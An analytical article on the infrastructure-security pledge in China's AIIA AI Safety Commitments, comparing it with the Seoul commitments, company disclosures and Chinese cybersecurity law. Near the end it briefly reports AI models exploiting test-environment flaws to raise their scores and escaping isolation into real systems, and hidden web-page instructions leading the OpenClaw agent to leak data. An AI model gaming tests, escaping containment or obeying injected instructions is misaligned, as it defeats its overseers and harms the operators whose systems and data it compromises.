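# The infrastructure security pledge in China's AI Safety Commitments

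## What the fourth commitment requires, and of whom

The AI Safety Commitments are six voluntary pledges that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed initially, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, and five more have joined since. In Commitment IV, the companies promise to secure the infrastructure of their AI systems, meaning the machines that run a model and the software around it. They agree to monitor this infrastructure, attack it themselves to find weak points, and have a plan ready for a real break-in.

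The AIIA is an industry body with close ties to the Chinese state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) led the institutions that founded it in October 2017, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). By February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). CAICT drafted the Commitments, runs the alliance's secretariat and collects companies' reports on their compliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) archives an English text under the date 1 December, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) puts the signing on 24 December.

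The pledges are not enforceable in court, but they may still carry weight. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that MIIT backs them and that earlier recommendations from AIIA working groups, in 2019 and 2020, fed into China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The other five commitments are as follows:

- Commitment I: appoint a person and a team responsible for AI safety, and manage risk from development through to deployment.
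- Commitment II: test models before each release or update.
- Commitment III: keep training data free of tampering, and encrypt and restrict access to operational data.
- Commitment V: publish safety measures and the limits of each model.
- Commitment VI: research the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots.

The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the title is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (the system does no harm) and security (nobody breaks into it). New America's translation of the AIIA's 2019 draft pledge on self-discipline uses "secure/safe". The December 2024 English text of the commitments refers to safety teams, which a July 2025 reissue changed to "security and safety teams". In Commitment IV, *anquan* means computer security, which a reader of the English title could easily miss. Commitment IV is much more specific on this subject than the 2019 draft,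 which had little more than a phrase about improving systems' "anti-tampering capabilities".

### Monitoring, testing and responding

The monitoring duty is to "develop robust capabilities for monitoring and protecting the software and hardware" in AI system deployments. In practice, monitoring means recording who connects to a machine, which programs run on it and how much data leaves it, and raising an alarm when the pattern looks wrong. Protecting means installing security updates, closing unused entry points and limiting who may log in. The companies promise to have the capability, but each decides for itself how much of its equipment to cover, how long to keep the records and how fast its staff must react to an alarm.

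The wording suggests that the monitoring duty covers deployment, the stage at which a finished model serves its users, but not the cluster of chips used for training. Training comes earlier, often on a separate cluster, where a new model's weights first exist. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) The Chinese text has the word for deployment, 部署, in the same place, so the wording is not a translation error. In Commitment I, the drafters wrote of the whole "development and deployment life cycle", which shows that they could name both stages when they meant both. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI security governance, also treats development, deployment and application separately, and places cloud and network security under deployment.

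Some evidence suggests that the pledge covers training as well as deployment. Commitment IV is titled simply "infrastructure security", and CAICT's deployment chapter includes among its good examples the code audits and penetration tests that the speech-technology company iFlytek ran on a model training platform. CAICT therefore does not seem to separate training from deployment very strictly. Still, a company that left its training cluster unmonitored could argue that it had kept to the letter of the pledge.

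The testing duty concerns penetration tests, in which specialists carry out authorised, simulated attacks on a system to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. In the red-teaming under Commitment II, by contrast, testers try to draw bad behaviour out of the model itself. A penetration tester may never interact with the model, and may get in through a forgotten administrator's page or an outdated software library.

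Signatories promise tests that are "regular and dynamic". Presumably that means on a schedule and also whenever the system changes, but the Commitments don't define the phrase or set an interval, so yearly and weekly tests would both qualify. Commitment II, by contrast, ties model testing to the release or update of a model. Commitment IV also leaves open whether the testers must come from outside the company.

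Companies also promise to "identify and report" the weaknesses they find, without specifying to whom. A report to the company's own head of security would satisfy the wording, and so would a report to a regulator or to the maker of the faulty software. This partly reflects a gap in the industry. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that Chinese companies still lacked an agreed process for finding, reporting, assessing and repairing AI risks, and that it was building a database of AI vulnerabilities to which security firms and independent researchers could contribute. More surprisingly, the sentence on testing covers assessing the risks but includes no explicit promise to repair what the testers found and no deadline for doing so, although one can read repair into the duty to protect.

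Incident response is the agreed procedure for dealing with a breach. Commitment IV includes emergency procedures, clear assignment of responsibility, and improvements afterwards. For example, if an access key leaks and a stranger starts copying files, staff follow the emergency procedures to cancel the key and disconnect the affected machines. Clear assignment of responsibility means they know who may take a paid service offline in the middle of the night, since uncertainty about this often causes delay. The improvements might include keys that expire after an hour.

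These are sensible components, and a company could write them all down in an afternoon. The Commitments contain no threshold for what counts as an incident, no deadline for containing one, and no requirement to rehearse the procedure or to tell customers, other signatories or the government. (Binding Chinese rules on reporting are a separate matter.)

The preamble places the companies under "the oversight of all stakeholders" without specifying who should check compliance. CAICT asked signatories for details of implementation by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI gives team structures and evaluation datasets as examples of what CAICT wanted, neither of which concerns infrastructure. Eighteen companies published practices that July, but in its January 2026 report CAICT still described testing as a future way to confirm that such disclosures are true. For now, the main evidence on Commitment IV is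 each company's own account.

### The Seoul commitments protect something else

Seven months earlier, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments had announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 companies from several countries. Singer thinks these commitments directly inspired the Chinese text because the wording is so similar. But the two documents have rather little in common on security. In AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...".

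That clause concerns only the weights of unreleased models, and the only attackers it names are employees and contractors who already have access. The Chinese Commitments mention neither weights nor insiders. Commitment IV covers equipment, whatever it holds, and the activities that keep it secure. Both apply when unreleased weights sit on a server that the company monitors and tests. Commitment IV also covers the training cluster itself, which the clause on weights does not. But it is less suited to catching an engineer who copies a weights file that he is entitled to open, since a simulated attack from outside would not reveal him.

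Singer judges the Chinese text more comprehensive than the Seoul text on data and infrastructure security, and its list of activities is. But the Seoul signatories must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, security controls for unreleased weights, which gives outsiders a document to examine. They also promise to encourage third parties to find and report vulnerabilities, whereas Commitment IV allows a company to do all the searching itself. The Seoul promises cover only the most capable general-purpose models, while Commitment IV applies to any AI system, including a face-recognition service.

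Three companies have signed both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that the list was updated that day. All three are model developers, and none of the large Chinese cloud companies has made the Seoul promise about weights.

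### Twenty-two companies, four kinds of business

By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories to the Chinese Commitments. The table groups them by their main business.

| Main business | First signatories, December 2024 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds and computing power | Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom AI, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine | none |
| AI models and applications, often on rented computing power | 01.AI, Ant Group, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Zhipu | none |
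| Security products and services | 360 | Qi An-Xin, Sangfor |
| Devices and network equipment | none | Honor, Vivo, ZTE |

These groupings are approximate. Huawei also makes phones and network equipment, Sangfor sells cloud systems, and SenseTime runs computing centres. Each signatory is also a particular legal entity. ByteDance signed through its cloud company, Volcano Engine, and China Telecom through its AI subsidiary, which is not the company that runs the group's cloud. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is not among the signatories. AGORA's list translates some names literally, with DeepSeek as DeepQuest and 01.AI as Zero One Everything, and gives MiniMax under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu.

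These differences matter because when one company rents computers from another, the two divide the security work. The provider secures the building, the chips, the physical network and the software that divides a machine among several customers. A customer that rents plain virtual machines secures whatever it puts on them, including the operating system, the program that serves the model, and the passwords and keys. If it rents a ready-made model service instead, the provider takes over most of this work, but the customer still secures its own accounts, keys and application. Neither side can do the other's part, because the provider does not normally look inside a customer's machine and the customer cannot inspect the provider's.

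CAICT's advice on secure deployment includes tasks for both cloud providers and their customers, but does not say who should do what. It recommends updating the cloud's operating system, which is the provider's job, and scanning container images (packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run), which often falls to the customer. CAICT also describes a fault that shows why these responsibilities should be assigned. When people used Ollama, a program for running models on their own machines, to run DeepSeek's models, it opened a network port by default with no login, so a stranger could reach the service from outside. Securing the cloud provider's hardware and DeepSeek's own servers would not fix this.

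For Alibaba or Tencent, Commitment IV covers at least the servers that run their own models. It may also cover the equipment that runs thousands of customers' AI systems, because the pledge refers to "AI system deployments" without specifying whose. The broad reading would make the pledge far more valuable, since a weakness in a large cloud can expose all its customers.

A developer that rents its infrastructure has a narrower task. It can monitor and test its own layer, but for anything beneath that it needs the provider's permission or must rely on the provider's assurances. After a break-in, it may need the provider's records to work out what happened. Even where both companies have signed, the Commitments don't require either to warn the other. A developer that publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, has no control over the machines on which other people run them. The monitoring duty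 can hardly extend to those machines, though signatories do promise appropriate safety measures for open-source releases in Commitment I.

Honor and Vivo can test a handset model before selling it and send out security updates afterwards. But buyers own their phones, so the constant monitoring that suits a data centre would mean watching customers. The security vendors' pledge covers the AI systems they run themselves, but they also sell monitoring and penetration tests that other signatories might buy to comply.

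### Later texts

In July 2025 CAICT led the release of an updated text in Shanghai, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The framework keeps Commitment IV and changes only one phrase in its English version, from "potential risks" to "potential risk scenarios", so the questions about frequency, reporting and training clusters remain open.

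The drafters rewrote Commitment VI to stress the misuse of AI in high-risk fields and removed its mention of agents and robots. They also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation and wider access to the benefits of AI. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, describe the revised version as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was absent. A reader objected in a comment on the article that it was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and CnAISDA's announcement lists no company signatures. The dispute makes little difference for infrastructure, because DeepSeek already accepted the same duties when it signed in December 2024.

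The AIIA has since returned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In early February 2026, thirteen companies signed agent safety commitments under its lead, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI does not describe the terms, and SESEC's account of the alliance's plenary on 3 February does not mention the commitments, so it is unclear whether they add anything on infrastructure. The alliance's other work on agents is relevant to infrastructure. After the agent software OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, Concordia AI reports, the AIIA chose to work mainly through cloud providers, and began to collect their best practices and run security tests.

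## What signatories have disclosed

CAICT had gathered best practices once before, starting in March 2025, from the signatories of the Commitments themselves. Concordia AI reports that CAICT planned to turn the answers into guidance for the whole industry. CAICT referred companies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explain how the two American developers judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Both documents have sections on security, but CAICT specifically encouraged signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk.

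The results appeared in July 2025 on a disclosure site that CAICT and the AIIA run. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes a list of signatories and brief summaries of 43 common practices. CAICT credits the practices to 18 companies, and its January 2026 report mentions no second round of collection. If all 18 are among the 22 signatories, the other four had reported nothing.

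The 43 entries cover all six commitments. CAICT's report does not give the number under each, but an even split would put about seven under Commitment IV, which covers infrastructure. In that case, either most of the 18 companies reported nothing on Commitment IV, or some entries cover several companies and readers can't tell which company does what.

CAICT says the companies' disclosures included safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response mechanisms. Only the emergency response mechanisms match a duty in Commitment IV, and that match is uncertain because they may be meant for other emergencies, such as a chatbot producing illegal content.

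### Practices with a company's name attached

CAICT's January 2026 report is more useful here than the totals because it gives examples from named companies. It does not link them to entries on the disclosure site, so it is unclear whether they are among the 43. The examples are favourable, since CAICT uses them to illustrate its own recommendations. CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for helping with the report, and some of the examples come from these companies.

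Tencent has the most prominent tool, a scanner called AI-Infra-Guard developed by its security research team, Zhuque Lab. According to CAICT, it can recognise 30 AI components and check them for flaws. A component is a ready-made piece of software, such as the program that serves a model to its users. Scanners of this type usually send requests to a machine, identify each program and version by comparing the replies with known patterns, and look up that version in a catalogue of known flaws. Such a scan could detect an Ollama service left open to strangers, because the service responds to requests from anyone. It would miss an uncatalogued flaw or a stolen administrator password.

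CAICT describes what the scanner can do, but not where Tencent has used it. A company can build an excellent scanner and still run outdated software on its own servers. Getting a laboratory's tool into routine use across a large group is also hard. CAICT observes that big companies usually make one business unit responsible for AI safety, and that this unit then struggles to coordinate the IT, research and legal departments.

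Tencent's other example is a service that monitors for newly discovered flaws using an AI software bill of materials, an inventory of the software components in an AI system. If someone publishes a serious flaw in a widely used library for running models, a company with an up-to-date inventory can see within minutes which systems contain the library and patch those first, instead of searching its servers one by one. This is close to what the monitoring duty requires. But CAICT presents the service as a commercial product, so the example is mainly about what Tencent offers customers. Tencent may well use it internally too, but CAICT doesn't say.

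The example from iFlytek is about the company's practice and not a product. Besides the model training platform, according to CAICT, its code audits and penetration tests covered the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a model, and the web pages that administrators use. CAICT does not state whose platform it was, though the natural reading is iFlytek's own. It names three weaknesses:

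- SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the system carries them out.
- Access beyond a user's rights, for example when an ordinary customer can open another customer's files by changing a number in the address.
- Unauthorised calls to an interface, which happen when the interface accepts requests without checking who sent them.

All three are old, well-understood faults in web software and have little to do with AI itself. That makes the example more credible, because attackers often get in through them. But the Chinese sentence could mean either that the testers found such weaknesses or only that they check for them.

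China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security risks. CAICT reports that they cover risks in infrastructure, in providing AI services and in using them, and that they give advice on system architecture and security strategy. They are the only example from a signatory that treats infrastructure as a separate risk category. CAICT includes no audit of whether staff follow them.

China Mobile Fujian, a provincial subsidiary, comes closest to describing actual monitoring. Its security staff had too many false alarms and too much manual analysis, so the company combined large language models, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's, with smaller specialised models to help. A related system takes in live feeds of malicious addresses, virus signatures and newly published flaws. CAICT claims large efficiency gains but gives no figures. The project uses AI to protect networks, and it's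 unclear whether it also monitors AI systems. The monitoring system is itself an AI deployment and would need the same protection as any other.

CAICT's report describes no infrastructure practices by the remaining signatories. For Alibaba, it describes a compliance scheme that covers personal information, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. For Ant Group, it describes filters for a financial assistant and a deepfake detector that the group's technology arm says is over 98% accurate on several test datasets. Baidu, Huawei, Volcano Engine, DeepSeek and the three security vendors have no security practices of their own in the report. This is weak evidence about what these companies do, since CAICT was choosing examples rather than surveying every practice. Alibaba, for instance, certainly has people monitoring its cloud, given the cloud's size.

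China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator that has not signed the Commitments, gave one of the fuller accounts. It described a control system with written responsibilities and checks at deployment, training, use and retirement. The company checks for data leaks, misuse of access rights and algorithm security problems, then sets requirements for fixing any it finds. The wording of Commitment IV is unclear on both training and fixing problems. China Unicom's account is also unverified, but it suggests that signing has little to do with how much a company discloses about its security.

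### Tencent and iFlytek against the three duties

The table compares the Tencent and iFlytek examples with the duties to monitor, test and respond. "Shown" means an outsider could examine something, such as a named product. "Asserted" means the only support is a statement from the company or CAICT.

| Duty | Tencent | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and protect | Shown: a named scanner. Asserted: continuous monitoring for new flaws, as a commercial product. Missing: use on Tencent's own systems, and the share of them it covers. | Asserted: code audits, which help with protection. Missing: any continuous monitoring. |
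| Run regular penetration tests | Missing. A scanner can prepare for a penetration test but does not replace one. | Asserted: tests on a training platform, model interfaces and administrators' pages. Missing: dates, frequency, who did the testing, results and repairs. |
| Prepare for incidents | Missing. | Missing. |

The evidence for Tencent is stronger than the evidence for iFlytek, but it concerns Tencent as a supplier of security tools, which is further from the pledge. I would rather know that a company tested its own training platform, even on its own word, than that it sells a good scanner. But regular testing takes sustained effort, and CAICT's single undated description of iFlytek's testing doesn't establish that the testing was regular. The description is as consistent with one test before a product launch as with monthly tests.

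The two empty cells for incident response are harder to interpret. CAICT lists emergency response mechanisms among the practices on the disclosure site, so at least one company has described one there. CAICT does not name the company, and its own report contains no example of a signatory handling or rehearsing for a break-in.

### Good enough to copy, too vague to check

Concordia AI reviewed the site when it opened and called the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail on what individual companies do. The named infrastructure examples in CAICT's later report support this judgement. Even the most specific, iFlytek's, is only one sentence long.

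CAICT sees voluntary pledges, along with published accounts of what companies do to meet them, as a way for the industry to build trust from the bottom up. It compares the site to the transparency reports Microsoft has published two years running. It also complains that vulnerability data, experience from past cases and technical defences are scattered among companies, so most firms have no shared experience to draw on when something goes wrong. Published practices could help with that.

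The two aims need different kinds of disclosure. A small company learning to secure a model server can use a generic summary, and may even prefer one, because the details of Tencent's network would not help it. A customer who wants to know whether Tencent's servers are secure needs facts about Tencent. CAICT set out to compile best practices, and the site seems to reflect that purpose. It is tolerably useful to the small company but almost no use to the customer.

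Companies have good reason to withhold some details, such as a map of the network or a list of unrepaired flaws, because publishing them would help attackers more than customers. But much of what is missing carries no such danger. A company could disclose how often an outside firm tests its systems, how quickly it repairs serious flaws, and when it last rehearsed a break-in. CAICT's report describes Tencent's scanner and then Atlantis, the system that won a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The report gives the average time Atlantis took to get from finding a flaw to repairing it, which was 45 minutes, but gives no repair time for any signatory.

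Outside testing would avoid much of the secrecy problem, because an examiner can see the details and publish only the result. CAICT named both disclosure and testing as its next steps in a July 2025 statement, reposted by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025). Its January 2026 report still left testing for the future, but suggested using sandboxes (isolated test environments) and cooperating with third parties. The report gave the example of a pilot in Singapore, where companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework and the organisers published the shared problems and best practices.

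CAICT tests AI systems, but its published tests don't cover how well companies secure their infrastructure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers the results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which measured how readily the models write faulty or malicious code. CAICT has since invited companies to register for a first batch of assessments in 2026, according to the ChinAI newsletter issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An assessment that companies register for could still be rigorous, but it would have to include their infrastructure to confirm anything about Commitment IV.

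### Did DeepSeek take part?

Elmgren and colleagues seem to imply that DeepSeek declined to sign the July 2025 Framework while its competitors signed. If it had, that would be a bad sign for its other pledges, including the one on infrastructure.

CAICT's own material does not support this. According to its July 2025 statement, as reproduced on Secrss, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released the Framework with representatives of institutions including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. The preamble describes the Framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members. It carries no company signatures, so Alibaba and Huawei are absent from it as well as DeepSeek. In January 2026 CAICT still counted signatories only for the original Commitments. Its total of 22 equals the first 17 plus the five that joined later, which suggests that none had withdrawn.

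The reader who objected to the article was right about the signatures but less accurate in calling the Framework a work plan. The Framework consists of first-person pledges that those making them promise to follow as a code of conduct. The plan for future work is in CAICT's accompanying statement, where CAICT undertakes to put the Framework into practice with "the companies that signed". This presumably means the companies that signed the Commitments, including DeepSeek, since CAICT names no separate signatories for the Framework.

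The same reader also wrote that DeepSeek had disclosed its practices in July 2025. CAICT's figures make this likely but do not prove it. Only five signatories joined late, so if all 18 companies that disclosed are signatories, at least 13 of them are among the original 17. Up to four original signatories may therefore have disclosed nothing, and CAICT's report does not name the 18. The report mentions DeepSeek as the maker of models that other organisations run, but does not describe how DeepSeek protects its own servers.

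## What Chinese standards and law add

China's Cybersecurity Law applies to every company that runs a network in the country, so DeepSeek has to secure its servers whether or not it reports on them. Much of Commitment IV repeats duties in that law, so the signatories partly promised what regulators could already require.

Several kinds of document have less force than law. National standards whose numbers begin with GB/T are recommendations, which a company may ignore unless a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, also publishes practice guides, which rank below national standards, and an AI Safety Governance Framework that it has revised every year since 2024. CAICT's advice has no formal force.

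### Monitoring and protection

The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, and an amendment in force since 1 January 2026 changed its numbering. Article 23 (formerly 21) requires network operators to monitor and record how their networks run and to keep the logs for at least six months, which makes the law stricter than the pledge on record-keeping. Operators must also guard against viruses and intrusions, back up and encrypt important data, and name a person responsible for network security.

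The law is also clearer about training. It defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information. A training cluster fits that definition, as does a public chatbot. An unmonitored training cluster would therefore violate Article 23, even if the wording of Commitment IV permits it.

Article 23 is based on a scheme called graded protection. Operators assign each information system to one of five levels, based on the harm that damage to it would cause, and register systems at level 2 or above with the police. The main standard, GB/T 22239-2019, lists the controls for each level. A cloud platform and a customer's system running on it are graded separately, so the cloud provider's grade doesn't cover a developer's own software. Large public services are commonly graded level 3, and the operator of a level 3 system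 must have it assessed at least once a year.

The 2026 amendment added an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the revision mainly signals policy and creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. The increase in general fines matters more to them. Under Article 61, an operator that neglects its security duties faces a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the problem, or the neglect endangers network security, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the managers responsible pay up to 100,000 yuan. A large data leak raises the company's fine to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. The maximum fine of 10 million yuan applies to especially grave cases, such as critical infrastructure losing its main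 functions. Before the amendment, an ordinary operator risked at most 100,000 yuan under this article. Even the new fines are small for Alibaba or Tencent, though an order to suspend a service would hurt them more.

None of these rules deals specifically with AI hardware. The nearest national standard is GB/T 45958-2025, a security framework for AI computing platforms. These platforms combine the chips, servers and management software that companies use to train and run models. TC260 issued the standard on 1 August 2025 and it took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing* (2025). The "T" in its number means it is voluntary. Such a framework helps engineers design a platform, but it gives outsiders few requirements they can hold a company to.

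On 12 January 2026, TC260 also adopted a practice guide on the security functions of AI accelerator chips, the processors that do most of the computation in training. The guide includes both technical requirements and assessment methods, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide* (2026). Buyers can use the assessment methods to test a chip, but the chip's maker has to build in the security functions, and most signatories buy or rent their chips.

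Chinese AI companies pay closer attention to another voluntary standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose public service could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The standard guides that assessment, so it is hard to avoid in practice. Most of it concerns training data and the content that models produce. Its predecessor, a TC260 technical document from February 2024, had a short passage on computing systems. The passage told providers to assess whether their supplies of chips, software and computing power were dependable, and recommended chips that verify their own start-up software. A provider could therefore complete the filing process with relatively little scrutiny of its servers.

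More standards are in development. CAICT reports that in July 2025 MIIT's committee on AI standards published a guide to building a system of AI security governance standards for industry. The guide is mainly a plan for how to structure that system, rather than a set of rules. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, which covers organisation, procedures and controls.

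### Three versions of the same framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had a separate entry for computing infrastructure, which covered the risks of attackers using up computing resources and of security threats spreading from one part of a shared system to another. The framework listed the theft of a model's parameters elsewhere, among the risks of models and algorithms. Its countermeasures included tracking flaws in hardware and software and repairing them promptly. Official guidance therefore included repair three months before companies signed the pledge, but Commitment IV's sentence on testing does not mention it.

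Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), it kept the structure of the first version but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework is not binding but might preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. The guide on accelerator chips came out four months later, which fits that prediction, although TC260 may have planned it anyway.

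The section on infrastructure is much more concrete in TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026). TC260 now lists chips, the platforms that schedule computing jobs, and the networks that link computing centres. It warns that flaws or back doors in any of them could let an attacker alter a model, steal its weights, hijack a training job or interrupt a computation. Weight theft has moved to this section from the one on models. A separate entry covers components, including development frameworks, communication libraries, and the plugins and skills that agents call on.

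The entry on supply chains has changed less. In both versions 1.0 and 3.0, it concerns foreign governments cutting China off from chips, software and tools. A company could prepare for this by stockpiling chips, but that wouldn't make its servers harder to break into. The entry on components covers the risk that someone plants malicious code in a widely used library.

Version 3.0 also describes break-ins by AI models themselves, a threat the pledge's drafters probably did not have in mind. TC260 cites reports of models that exploited flaws or misconfigurations in a test environment to improve their scores, escaped their isolation and broke into real systems outside. Monitoring only for attacks from outside would miss this, because the traffic starts inside the company's own network.

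新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, says version 3.0 of the framework was released on 14 September 2026 and that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, guided its drafting. The framework remains voluntary, but 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. In a fuller version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter notes that version 3.0 strengthens management of open-source and supply-chain security and prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models.

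For instructions that an engineer could follow on Monday morning, CAICT's deployment advice is better than any version of the framework. It recommends:

- limiting which zones of a cloud may communicate with each other, and correcting faulty settings;
- installing security patches promptly, closing unused ports, and giving each account only the rights it needs;
- taking container images only from trusted registries, so that nobody slips in an altered package;
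- encrypting data both in storage and in transit, and requiring more than a password to log in.

CAICT also ties some of these tasks to a model's launch. It says staff should test the configuration and fix any problems before the launch, scan for flaws during it, and keep updating afterwards. All this is ordinary good practice for any cloud system and roughly what a more detailed Commitment IV would contain, but no signatory has promised to follow these recommendations.

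### Penetration tests and the repair of flaws

The law covers simulated attacks less fully. Operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public, must assess their security at least once a year and report the results to the authorities. China does not publish a full list of these operators, but they likely include those running large telecom networks and clouds. For other companies, the closest requirement is the yearly assessment at level 3 of graded protection. It usually includes a penetration test, but much of it consists of interviews and checks of documents and settings. Companies with level 2 systems have no comparable yearly duty.

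Commitment IV therefore adds most on testing, because its promise of "regular and dynamic" tests also covers systems that the law does not cover. An AI company may replace the software that serves its model several times between yearly assessments.

The law fills the pledge's gap on repair. Rules on security flaws in network products, in force since September 2021, require operators who learn of a flaw in their own systems to verify it and fix it promptly. Makers of hardware and software must also report flaws in their products to an MIIT platform within two days. Tencent would therefore have to report a flaw in a program it supplies to others, but if it found a badly set password on one of its own servers, it would have to fix the problem without needing to tell MIIT.

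These rules do not create a shared channel for AI flaws, and CAICT acknowledges that the industry still lacks one. It says some risks keep spreading because companies assess them late or fix them incompletely. CAICT's AI vulnerability database, which has rules for submitting flaws and judging their value, will be most useful for flaws in software that many companies share, but it cannot address a mistake in one company's private configuration.

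Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional tests for back doors in open-source components, among other things, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The evidence on Commitment IV lacks both third-party verification and regulators' spot checks.

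CAICT's best-known tests measure how a model responds, not how secure its infrastructure is. For its AI Safety Benchmark, CAICT worked with more than 30 organisations to assemble over a million test items, which it uses with some 20 attack methods, including prompts designed to make a model break its rules. In the coding tests, for instance, Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. That is worrying, but the figure would be the same however well the computer running the model was protected.

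Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, added tests of dangerous capabilities such as deception, of safety in particular industries, and of agents and agent platforms. The agent and platform tests could cover infrastructure, since an agent platform consists partly of servers and permissions. But according to Concordia AI, the first results of 2026 were about agents on personal devices and whether they refuse harmful tasks.

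One category in CAICT's 2026 test programme is labelled "AI infrastructure". ChinAI lists one test under it, an assessment of the "AI coding autonomy rate", which does not sound like a check on server security. A test of whether model development platforms are trustworthy, listed under another heading, looks more relevant. CAICT issues certificates for these tests, but it has anonymised most past results, so a customer could not have used those results to compare two signatories.

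### Incident response

Incident response has the firmest legal basis of the three duties. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law (formerly Article 25) requires operators to have an emergency plan. When an incident occurs, they must activate the plan, repair the damage and report to the authorities. The fines in Article 61 apply to this duty too.

The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, add the deadlines that Commitment IV lacks. An operator of critical information infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other companies must report it to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must submit an analysis of causes, responsibility and lessons learned. This requirement is quite close to the pledge's promise of improvement afterwards.

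The measures apply only above a threshold, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. Stolen model weights don't fit these thresholds neatly, because they aren't a set of personal records and the company still has its own copy, which makes the direct loss hard to estimate. Officials could still treat the theft as serious if they regard the weights as sensitive data. For leaks of personal data below the threshold, Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to notify the authorities and, unless it has effectively prevented harm, the people affected.

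TC260 has written voluntary guidance specifically for AI providers. Its September 2025 guide to emergency response for generative AI services explains how to classify and grade incidents and which management and technical measures to take, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). An agreed scale for AI incidents helps an engineer decide whom to alert when a chatbot begins to reveal other customers' conversations, a situation where a general rule on cybersecurity incidents gives little help.

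### OpenClaw and the move to specific instructions

The response to OpenClaw in 2026 shows how quickly Chinese guidance can become specific when several agencies are concerned about one piece of software. OpenClaw lets an AI agent act on a user's computer, so a badly configured copy is dangerous. MIIT's National Vulnerability Database issued the first warning on 5 February, about high risks in certain versions. In mid-March CNCERT, the national emergency response team, described known flaws, malicious plugins and hidden instructions in web pages that could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which received over a million views on one social network.

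Concordia AI then describes a shift from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Neither Commitment IV nor CAICT's general deployment advice divides the work this way. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation and configuration to removal, including the choice of a cloud environment. CAICT and researchers at two universities disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and produced a patch.

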